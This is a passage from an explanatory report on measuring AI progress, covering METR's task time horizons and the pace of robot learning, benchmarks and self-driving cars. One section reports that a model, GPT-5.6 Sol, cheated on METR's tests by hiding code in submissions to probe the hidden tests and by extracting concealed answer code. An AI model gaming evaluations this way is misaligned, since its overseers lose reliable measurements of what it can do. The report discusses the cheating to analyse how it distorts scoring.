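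This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the experts' guesses for the longest tasks are twice the true times, while the measured times for short tasks are correct. The latest horizons would then be about half as long as they seem. On METR's figures, the horizon doubled about 6.5 times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. This correction would leave 5.5 doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to roughly 155. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could have the opposite effect. If so, the times for those tasks would be too short for an ordinary expert, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. Testing this would require data on who attempted which task, which the analyst has requested from METR.

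### Running out of long tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, did not take the 12 hours literally because the task set had few very long tasks, the times for those were more often guessed, and the model passed nearly every task.

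METR calculates such an interval by redrawing its data many times. Each time, it picks task families, tasks and runs at random, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. The interval leaves out the most extreme 5% of the results. When a model fails on only a few tasks, some redraws miss most of the failures, so the fitted curve doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the set. The many successes on shorter tasks keep the lower end of the interval from moving as much. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is therefore 5.5 times the central estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.5.

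The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans about 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. If leading models had stopped improving at around this level, their intervals would have overlapped with those of models still on the trend, and the stall could have taken a year or more to show on the chart. A sudden acceleration would have taken just as long to show.

METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The time-horizon scale has no upper limit in principle, but any particular set of tasks does. The best models had by then reached that limit, so METR's benchmark had saturated much as HumanEval did.

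### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

Seven weeks later, the same test produced three very different horizons for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, and METR (2026) reported that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

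| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure probably makes the horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, because Sol had cheated so much on them. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, means only that the remaining data could not rule out enormous values.

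METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement, and the choice between them could change the conclusion about progress. Under the standard rule, the best estimate for Sol in June is slightly below the one for Opus 4.6 in February, which could look like the start of a plateau. If the cheating counts as success, Sol's horizon is more than 20 times as long, a gain that would take about 20 months at the 131-day rate.

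METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend. That is a sensible judgement about one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, it is not fresh evidence that the trend has continued. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester with different instructions might have got different horizons. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the report, but says the company's review did not change the conclusions.

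### The November 2026 update

METR responded to the shortage by adding longer tasks. In a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

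That is about 110 days, between the 131 and 89 days of the January revision, and it amounts to tenfold growth in a year. A rough check gives a similar answer. The increase from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra is a factor of 7.5, or 2.9 doublings, in a little over nine months, which is about one doubling every three months. The two figures come from different task sets, and "about a working week" is imprecise, so the agreement shows only that the numbers are roughly the right size.

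The update makes a plateau in 2026 unlikely for this kind of software work. If horizons had stopped growing after Opus 4.6, a model from the autumn should have failed most week-long tasks. But it is still uncertain how long the tasks take humans. Faisal says the added tasks were "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original set, and the longer a task is, the harder it is to pay several experts to finish it. A 3.6-month doubling time is good evidence that horizons are still growing rapidly, but weaker evidence that they are growing faster than they did in 2024 or 2025.

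If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour week and β is still 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about eight hours, or one working day.

### Time horizons outside software

In 2025 METR applied the same idea to other fields to see whether software was a special case. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon were five hours in software and a thousand times shorter in another field, it would have an even chance of completing a task in that field that takes a person about 18 seconds.

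If the growth rates really are similar, gaps like this amount to only a few years. A field whose horizon is a hundredth as long as software's is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach software's present level in about 2.4 years at 131 days per doubling, or about 3.6 years at the older rate of 196 days. A thousandfold gap would take about 50% longer to close.

These calculations assume that the lagging field keeps growing at the software rate, which is doubtful where checkable tasks are scarce. METR's comparison found exponential growth in more than one field, which is encouraging for anyone who expects general progress. But the date when the slowest field will catch up is still very uncertain, because with a doubling time of a year instead of 131 days, catching up would take 6.6 years instead of 2.4.

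## Training robots with neural networks

Practice is slower and more expensive for robots than for coding agents. When a robot drops a jar, someone has to sweep up the glass before the next attempt. Robot developers still use the same cycle of training and testing, and their methods differ mainly in where the training data comes from.

### From an instruction to a movement

Researchers call the network that chooses a robot's movements a policy. Several times a second, it takes in the latest camera images, the position of each joint and usually an instruction in words, and it puts out a short plan:

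(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = f(images, joint positions, instruction)

Here f is the policy and H is the number of steps in the plan. Each a is a list with one number per motor, such as the angle a joint should reach next. A robot with two seven-joint arms and two grippers needs 16 numbers per step. The robot typically carries out part of the plan, then the policy uses new observations to make another.

A vision-language-action model is a policy of this kind. Developers usually build one from a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so it doesn't have to learn what a watering can looks like from robot data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind giving a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 the command "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf".

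A typical model would cut the camera images into small patches and turn each patch, and each piece of the instruction, into a list of numbers. Its layers would then relate the words "watering can" to the patches that show one. While the can is out of reach, the model's output moves the robot's legs towards the table. Once the can is close, the same instruction with new images makes the robot reach for the can, grasp it, and then walk towards the shelf. If the can slips, the next images show it on the floor, and a well-trained model makes the robot reach for it again.

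Google divides longer jobs between two models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps and tracks progress, while the vision-language-action model moves the robot. Together they can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

### Where the practice comes from

The most direct method is imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while the robot records the images and the commands, and the network learns to predict the commands from the images. A simple measure of its error is the squared difference between the person's movement and the predicted one. Minimizing this error can fail badly when two different movements would work. If half the operators pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest average error goes through the cup. Many newer models therefore start from random numbers and refine them into one complete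 movement, much as image generators do, so the movement can pass on one side.

Imitation also suffers from drift. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the task's length. Demonstrations also tend to be slow, which *GEN-1* (Generalist, 2026) attributes to delays, poor visibility and the operator's inability to feel what the robot is touching.

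Reinforcement learning in simulation needs no human demonstrations, and thousands of simulated robots can practise a task at once. But simulated friction, cloth and cables never behave quite like real ones, and a policy can come to depend on the differences. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube, randomly varying properties such as the cube's size and the friction so that reality would look like one more variation. The training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the hand completed the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so the network learned only the finger movements.

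Simulation has worked better for walking. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), Ai and colleagues generated about 1,000 robot bodies with two, four or six legs. They trained a separate expert policy for each body, then one general policy to imitate all the experts. The general policy could control real robots it had never encountered. In *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), an article from the chip company NVIDIA, Docca reports that researchers are now using simulation for finer work such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

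Human video is far more plentiful than robot recordings, but it doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to make the same movements. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a "world action model", partly solves this problem by predicting future camera images as well as actions. This lets it learn what should happen next from a video of someone pushing a plug into a socket, even without any motor commands. Yi (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that the robot still needs some general movement data of its own to learn how its body works. Generalist takes an approach between video and remote control, in which people wear or hold inexpensive devices that record their hand movements while they work.

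Practice on the real robot removes the gap between simulation and reality, but it takes time, wears down the hardware and requires supervision. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, used this method for its π*0.6 model in November 2025. It trained a second network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing, which turns a single pass or fail at the end into feedback on each movement. Learning from experience can also help a robot outperform the people who taught it. Generalist credits it with helping GEN-1 work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks.

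Developers usually combine these methods. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine that recurred across its partners' projects, in which a team collects demonstrations, trains a model, tests it on the robot, and uses the failures to decide what to collect next. One partner, Almond, spent four days on this to get a robot to smooth the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

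### From single robots to shared models

After the cube-solving hand, OpenAI closed its robotics team, and Google turned to training robots to imitate demonstrations on a larger scale. For RT-1 (2022), its researchers spent 17 months collecting about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots. RT-2 (2023) started from a large model that had already learned from web images and text. Google rounded each part of a movement to one of 256 levels and wrote the levels as text, so the model could produce movements the same way it produced words. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, though no robot demonstration had taught it what "extinct" means.

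Later in 2023, Google and 21 research institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot into a dataset called Open X-Embodiment. Models trained on the pooled data often did better than those individual laboratories had trained on their own data. The result showed that data from one robot could help train another, so laboratories no longer had to start from nothing with each new machine.

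### The systems of 2025 and 2026

Physical Intelligence has pursued this kind of transfer furthest in public. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) dates the company's first general model, π0, to October 2024. The company trained π0.5, in 2025, on data from several sources, including simpler robots with one arm or no wheels, so that the model would learn where objects belong as well as how to grip them. A later version, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms after training on folding only with much smaller, hobby-grade arms. It had learned how the industrial arms moved from training on other jobs, but had to find a new way of folding with them.

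Google DeepMind released its first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, was the first version to control a humanoid's whole body instead of only its upper body. It can tie knots with a five-fingered hand, and a smaller model in the same family can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. But Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, judged that dexterity still lagged. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a successor less than four months later, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists dexterity, reliability and speed of learning among the new version's aims.

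Generalist, founded in 2024, trains its models from scratch on physical data. Machine Heart's *Why VLA Pioneers Are Abandoning Vision‑Language‑Action Models* reports that Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, published a critique of the vision-language-action approach after the company launched its GEN-1 model. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reports that its next model, GEN-1.5, could attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory, and the weights stay the same. Over ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59% of the time.

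This matters if general intelligence is judged by whether a system learns as efficiently as a person. A robot that opens a zip after seeing it done once has learned quickly, if the task was really new to it. Generalist says it did not deliberately include the test tasks in the training data, but the data covers millions of activities, so the company can't easily rule out similar tasks. Generalist itself compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows.

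| Developer | Latest release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 2.5 (10 November 2026) | Improvements in dexterity, reliability and speed of learning |
| NVIDIA | GR00T 2 (9 November 2026) | Joint prediction of images and movements |
| Physical Intelligence | Online access to its newest models, unnamed (13 October 2026) | Other companies can train the models on their own data |
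| Figure | A new model for its humanoids (October 2026) | Use of learned skills in unfamiliar homes |
| Generalist | GEN-1.5 (August 2026) | Learning from one demonstration |
| Dyna Robotics | DYNA-2 (August 2026) | Pretraining on over a million hours of human video |

The entry for Figure comes from *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). Runway's *Praxis-1* adapts the company's video-generating technology to control robots, and general-purpose language models can now control them too. According to Yi, GPT-6 Astra performed well on one robot benchmark but took 18.56 seconds per decision. GEN-1.5 outputs 100 movement steps a second, so it would produce more than 1,800 in that time. A slow, capable model could still plan for a fast one, as in Google's division of labour.

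### How much data robots have

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Meta trained its Llama 3 models (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 730 million hours to read that much. Physical data comes in far smaller amounts:

| Data | Hours |
|---|---|
| DROID, a pooled academic dataset (2024) | 350 |
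| GR00T 2, remote-controlled robots | 23,500 |
| GR00T 2, first-person human video | 403,000 |
| GEN-0 (November 2025) | 270,000 |
| GEN-1 (April 2026) | Over 500,000 |
| DYNA-2, first-person human video | Over 1,000,000 |

By this measure, Llama 3 was trained on about 1,500 times as much material as GEN-1. The comparison is crude because an hour of video contains more raw information than an hour of reading, though much of the video's information is repetitive.

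The large training datasets also consist mostly of recordings of people. Remote-controlled robots supplied only about 5% of the hours of data used to train GR00T 2. In 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described its data collection as a robot data operation, but in its account of GEN-1 the company says that neither GEN-0 nor GEN-1 used any robot data in pretraining. GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated.

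Robot hours are scarce because they take a lot of labour to record. Fifty people at laboratories on three continents took a year to record DROID's 350 hours. Companies rarely publish their costs, but a rough calculation shows why they prefer to record people. If a robot operator costs $30 an hour, wear on the robot adds $10, and half the time goes on resetting objects and making repairs, each usable hour costs $80 and 500,000 hours cost $40 million. If someone who is already at work will wear a recording device for $10 an hour, the same number of hours costs $5 million.

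At $10 an hour, 730 million hours of recordings would cost $7.3 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford. They would also need the equivalent of 365,000 people recording full-time for a year, doing work varied enough to be useful. Generalist was adding over 10,000 hours a week in late 2025. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 730 million hours would take about 1,400 years.

### Whether more data predictably helps

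A scaling law would tell developers what they get for this money. In its GEN-0 experiments, Generalist trained copies of a model on different amounts of data, trained each further on particular tasks, and measured how well it predicted the next movement. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each group of tasks. If α were 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%. Halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data, which means going from 270,000 hours to about 276 million. The formula also implies that enough data would eventually remove all error, which can't be right because two people might reasonably make different movements in the same situation.

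Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot, since one badly timed mistake can ruin a task even if every other movement is accurate. Generalist therefore also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and found that more pretraining data raised success rates. It also found that the variety and quality of the data mattered more than the amount, which makes a scaling law stated in hours of data less reliable. GEN-1.5's error kept falling through eight months of training, but the company changed the model and the algorithms during that time, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone.

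NVIDIA reports a better-controlled test in which adding more human video raised GR00T 2's average progress through 72 real tasks from 50% to 70%. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced the "first true scaling law in robotics" for DYNA-2, although Generalist had claimed to be first nine months earlier. All three companies have robot models to promote, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without the same data.

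Smaller academic studies have found similar results. In 2024 Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that a policy's performance in new places improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in its training data. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping much. Ai and colleagues found that their walking policy worked better on unfamiliar bodies as they trained it on more bodies, though they called the evidence preliminary. These results make it likely that more varied data will keep improving robots for a while, but they don't establish how far the improvement will go.

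### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Physical skills feel easy to us because we have elaborate machinery for them, which a computer has to acquire from nothing.

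Generalist sees support for this in its own results. Its model with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) stopped learning from new data early in training, while versions with six and seven billion kept improving. Researchers had seen the same thing in language models with around ten million parameters. The company suggests that physical skill may need a larger network before it starts to develop. The hundredfold difference is hard to interpret because the two sets of experiments used different data and measured different errors. A seven-billion-parameter model is also small compared with the leading language models, so the result does little to show that folding a shirt takes more computation than proving a theorem.

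Robots have learned to walk well but are still less skilled with their hands. On the evolutionary account, walking should be the harder skill for a machine, because animals walked long before any of them used tools. The supply of practice explains the order better. Robots can get more useful practice at walking in simulation, because simulators can model feet on the ground more accurately than fingers on a cable.

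Moravec may still be right about the cause, but indirectly. People write at length about algebra and chess because they find them difficult, but almost nobody writes down how hard to grip an egg. The text that language models learn from therefore contains little about the skills that evolution made effortless. If this lack of data is the main obstacle, robots should keep improving as companies record more physical work. Moravec's stronger claim, that these skills are inherently harder to compute, would gain support if robots still lagged after training on hundreds of millions of hours of varied physical work.

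## Measuring how fast robots improve

To see whether more data is making robots steadily better, researchers have to compare this year's robots with last year's. Robots are harder to compare than coding agents. Two groups can easily run the same coding tasks on their own computers, but groups testing robots usually have different arms, cameras and kitchens.

### Why robot results are hard to compare

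A laboratory that repeats another's robot experiment on slightly different equipment may get a much lower score from the same model. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) describes a simulation experiment that kept every task the same and changed only the robot's setup, such as the camera mounting, the height of the table or the pads on the gripper. Across nine vision-language-action models, 93% of attempts succeeded with the original setup, 77% with moderate changes and 51% with severe ones.

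People affect the results too. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, and a cup placed a few centimetres closer to the robot may be easier to reach. Testers can avoid resets by letting the robot carry on from where it stopped, but then a part it dropped during one job is still missing during later ones. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which proposes a factory benchmark of this kind, warns that treating the jobs in one run as independent trials would make the result look more certain than it is.

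Companies often present their robots in videos, and viewers seldom learn how many attempts failed before the one on film. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much such selection can matter. The team's system for simulated housework succeeded in about 41% of attempts, but the figure rose to 79.5% when they kept only the best of their past attempts at each version of each task.

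### What twenty trials can show

Testers often run a real robot just 20 times on each task, because every attempt takes minutes and somebody's attention. Suppose it succeeds 12 times. The observed success rate is 60%, but the rate over thousands of attempts could be well above or below that. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to estimate the range:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

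Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.6 and n = 20, the part before the ± sign is 0.696, the part after it is 0.235, and the divisor is 1.192. The interval runs from 0.461/1.192 to 0.931/1.192, or 39% to 78%.

A rival that succeeds in 14 of 20 trials has an interval of 48% to 85% for its true success rate, so it is unclear which robot is better. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate of 83%, which would mean failing about one time in six.

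Grading partial progress reduces the number of trials needed to detect a difference in performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that would take 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but took only 18 when the testers scored how far each robot got. Simulation helps more, because extra trials are easy to run. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the RoboEval contest of November 2026, where the top three entries were almost level on the 50 official variations of each task. The organisers separated them by running 1,000 new variations per task. All three succeeded at least 98.9% of the time, which left little room to measure further progress.

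### Fixed tasks and altered ones

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a common first test for a new vision-language-action model. In its four standard sets of ten tasks, a simulated arm does things like putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. Developers train the model on demonstrations of the same tasks, in scenes that differ little from the test scenes. By May 2026, *See What Matters* had described LIBERO scores as highly saturated. RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 tasks for two arms, is nearing saturation too, with several scores around 95% in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026).

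High scores on fixed tasks can hide a lot of weakness. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, and success fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to things like the camera's position or the arm's starting pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) gives results by type of change for a newer model, ABot-M0, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does the same for one called w²VLA:

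| What changed | ABot-M0 | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.8% | 88.6% |
| Lighting | 94.9% | 87.0% |
| Background | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Wording of the instruction | 83.9% | 88.6% |
| Layout of the objects | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Camera position | 65.7% | 9.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60.8% | – |

Both models handle new lighting and backgrounds well. They do worse when objects are in different positions, which requires the robot to move differently, and w²VLA hardly works when the camera is moved. ABot-M0 had no extra training on the altered tasks, so its scores of 66% and 61% on the two hardest changes suggest that models have become more robust since 2025.

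The results for reworded instructions are harder to interpret, because *LIBERO-Plus* found that many models ignored the instruction completely. If a scene was paired with only one task in training, a model can do that task without using the instruction, so rewording it doesn't lower the model's score.

### Household tasks that last for minutes

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is an annual contest in which a simulated robot with wheels and two arms does housework, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The 2026 contest had 100 tasks in seven houses. The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people steering the robot. The demonstrations average just under six minutes, and an entry must finish each task within 1.5 times the average human time for that task.

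According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the 2025 winner completed the task in 12.4% of its attempts. The 2026 winner, a team called The North Star, did so in 48.2%. The winning Q-score, which determines the ranking and gives credit for each part of the goal the robot achieves, rose from 0.260 to 0.683.

Half of the 2026 tasks were new and the time limit was shorter, so the 2025 and 2026 winners took different tests. The second-place team, He and colleagues, published separate results for the 50 old tasks. Their system completed 38.1% of attempts, against 11.2% for the 2025 winner on the public versions of those tasks. The shorter time limit should have made success harder, so this threefold rise is probably a real improvement.

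The 2025 winners improved less. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that a longer-trained version of their model raised the Q-score on the old tasks from 0.260 to 0.371. The robot did fewer steps in the wrong order and fell over less, but the most common problem, clumsy grasping and placing, hardly changed. The score for cooking bacon dropped from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten test versions of that task, the tray was on the lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 cm lower than in every training demonstration.

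Hidden tests also matter in robotics. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids teams to assemble a submission from their best attempts, and the organisers rerun the top entries on versions of the tasks that the teams haven't seen. The system from He and colleagues scored almost the same on the public and hidden versions. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* fell from 0.641 to 0.498. Its developers blame the smaller language model they had to use as a coordinator in the hidden test. But their action model without any coordinator also fell, from as high as 0.604 on the public versions to 0.495 on the hidden ones, so choosing the best settings on the public versions probably explains part of the drop.

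### Real robots and unfamiliar rooms

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compares robot policies without a standard test environment. Testers at seven universities used the same type of robot but chose their own tasks and surroundings. They ran two policies on each task without knowing which was which, and judged which did better. More than 600 of these paired trials produced a ranking of seven policies. The method covers far more situations than one laboratory could set up. Because policies are scored only against each other, it can't saturate, but it also can't show whether the top policy succeeds at 30% of tasks or 90%.

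In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink, in homes that were not in the training data. The model did better as the company added more homes to the training data. With about 100 locations, it did nearly as well as a model that had also trained in the test home. This is good evidence that robots can do familiar jobs in new homes, though the scores included partial credit for unfinished jobs.

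Success rates on real robots are still moderate. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports results for 12 tabletop tasks, with a separate policy trained for each task and run 20 times. The policies succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 27% for π0.5. Their results ranged from 17 successes out of 20 at pushing back a keyboard to 4 out of 20 at fetching eye drops or medicine and putting them back.

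Researchers have recently begun running general language models on these tests. *RoboDojo* (2026) introduced a benchmark with both simulated and real-world rankings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had GPT-6 Astra control the benchmark's simulated robot arms directly, with no robot training. It completed 22.5% of attempts, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 trained policies on the public ranking. The older GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same controls. Astra did well on tasks that depend on understanding, such as arranging blocks to solve an equation, but succeeded at only 4% of those that need precision.

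| Test | What the robot does | High score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 40 short tabletop tasks, simulated | 96.8% (October 2026) | Yes |
| LIBERO-Plus | The same tasks with changes | 80.0% (October 2026) | No |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 two-armed tasks, simulated | 96.0% (2026) | Nearly |
| RoboEval | Fixed tasks, simulated | 99.3% (November 2026) | Yes |
| RoboDojo | 42 varied tasks, simulated | 22.5% (September 2026) | No |
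| BEHAVIOR Challenge | 100 household tasks, simulated | 48.2% (November 2026) | No |

The RoboDojo score depends heavily on the time allowed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9% for Astra when it could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps.

### Twenty years of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are robots too, and they have the longest public record of gradual improvement. In March 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could complete a 142-mile desert course. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's winning car took under seven hours.

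Self-driving cars took much longer to enter ordinary service than the people building them expected. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin thought the public would have them within five years. In 2019 Tesla's Elon Musk predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Google's project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Tesla began carrying paying robotaxi passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the car.

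Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, doubling every seven months. But ride counts measure the size of the business, and a company can add cars without making them drive any better.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Deaths are too rare for a similar comparison, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.5 over that distance.

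The long wait between the desert race and the taxi service largely came from the need for reliability. Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability cuts failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000, even though the gain is less than one percentage point. A household robot that does 100 jobs a day would go from one failure a day to one every 100 days.

Reliability like this is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. For 99.99%, the tester needs about 30,000, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes per trial.

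California made companies testing self-driving cars report how often a driver had to take over, which gives a rough rate of progress. Waymo's miles per takeover rose from about 1,240 in its first report, covering the period to late 2015, to about 29,900 in 2020, doubling every 13 months. The figure fell to about 8,000 in 2021, as the company expanded in San Francisco's denser traffic. Companies also decided for themselves which takeovers to count. If the doubling time is roughly 13 months, cutting failures a hundredfold takes about seven years.

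### Whether robots have a doubling time

Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, calculated a doubling time for robots directly. They gave nine general language models control of a real two-armed robot and ran 20 trials on each of six RoboDojo tasks, with at most 40 actions per trial. The best score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days.

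That is more than twice as fast as METR's 131-day doubling time for software, but the two numbers measure different things. Leet and colleagues scored the share of each task completed, and the best models had already reached 48%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they can double only about once more. The record also covers only four months and starts with models that were very poor at the tasks.

The BEHAVIOR results can be roughly compared with software progress in METR's unit, task length. If success at housework falls with task length along the same logistic curve as success at software, the rise from 11.2% to 38.1% on the 50 old tasks increases the number inside σ by 1.59. Dividing by β, the steepness of the curve, gives the number of doublings in task length, which is 2.6 if β is 0.6 and 1.6 if β is 1. Over a year, that is one doubling every 140 to 230 days, somewhat slower than software.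 The estimate rests on two contests, and the value of β for housework is a guess.

The 2026 winner completed about half of a set of tasks that average six minutes, so its 50% horizon is very roughly six minutes. The best software agents have a horizon of about 40 hours, which is 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings. Robots would need 3 to 5.5 years to reach software's present level at the BEHAVIOR rates, and more than 9 years at 13 months per doubling. Even then, they would have reached it in a simulator, with 200 demonstrations of every task.

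No single doubling time describes how fast robots improve. Their skill at simulated housework may be growing nearly as fast as software skill, but their reliability on public roads improved at about a third of that pace in the only long record.

### Whether the gap with software will close

Progress in language models now carries over to robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often on RoboDojo as the older GPT-5.5, although both used the same controls and neither had any training for it. Robot developers didn't have to collect new data for that gain.

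Language models can also write robot software. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra practise on training versions of household tasks and keep notes on what worked. In the test, it wrote short programs that measured distances in the camera images and sent one goal at a time to a conventional controller. On 14 tasks, chosen mostly because the trained policy was bad at them, Astra's Q-score averaged 0.639, against 0.108 for the policy. Astra also solved every short recovery exercise the team tried, such as picking up a dropped object. The team did not have time to train the policy on these recoveries, but if such training works, AI could supply many of the demonstrations that people now record by hand.

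The main drawback is speed. Astra's attempts ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars each. The simulator pauses while the model computes, whereas a pan on a real stove would keep heating. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* adds that safety and wear prevent real robots from simply taking ten times as many steps. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 recorded trials because its commands were damaging the equipment.

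Slowness and cost will probably soon matter less. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, the fastest model's work rate rose 4.4-fold between July and October 2026, and the lowest cost per step of a task fell 6.2-fold. Clumsiness seems harder to fix, since another year of training barely reduced it in the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner. Proving reliability will also stay slow, because better software doesn't shorten 1,000 hours of trials on real machines. A company with 100 robots could finish them in ten hours, but would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

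## Choosing a scale and a curve

A neural network's test score can double only a few times before it reaches the maximum, but the length of task the network can finish has no upper limit. Whether progress looks exponential or appears to stall therefore depends partly on what the chart's vertical axis measures.

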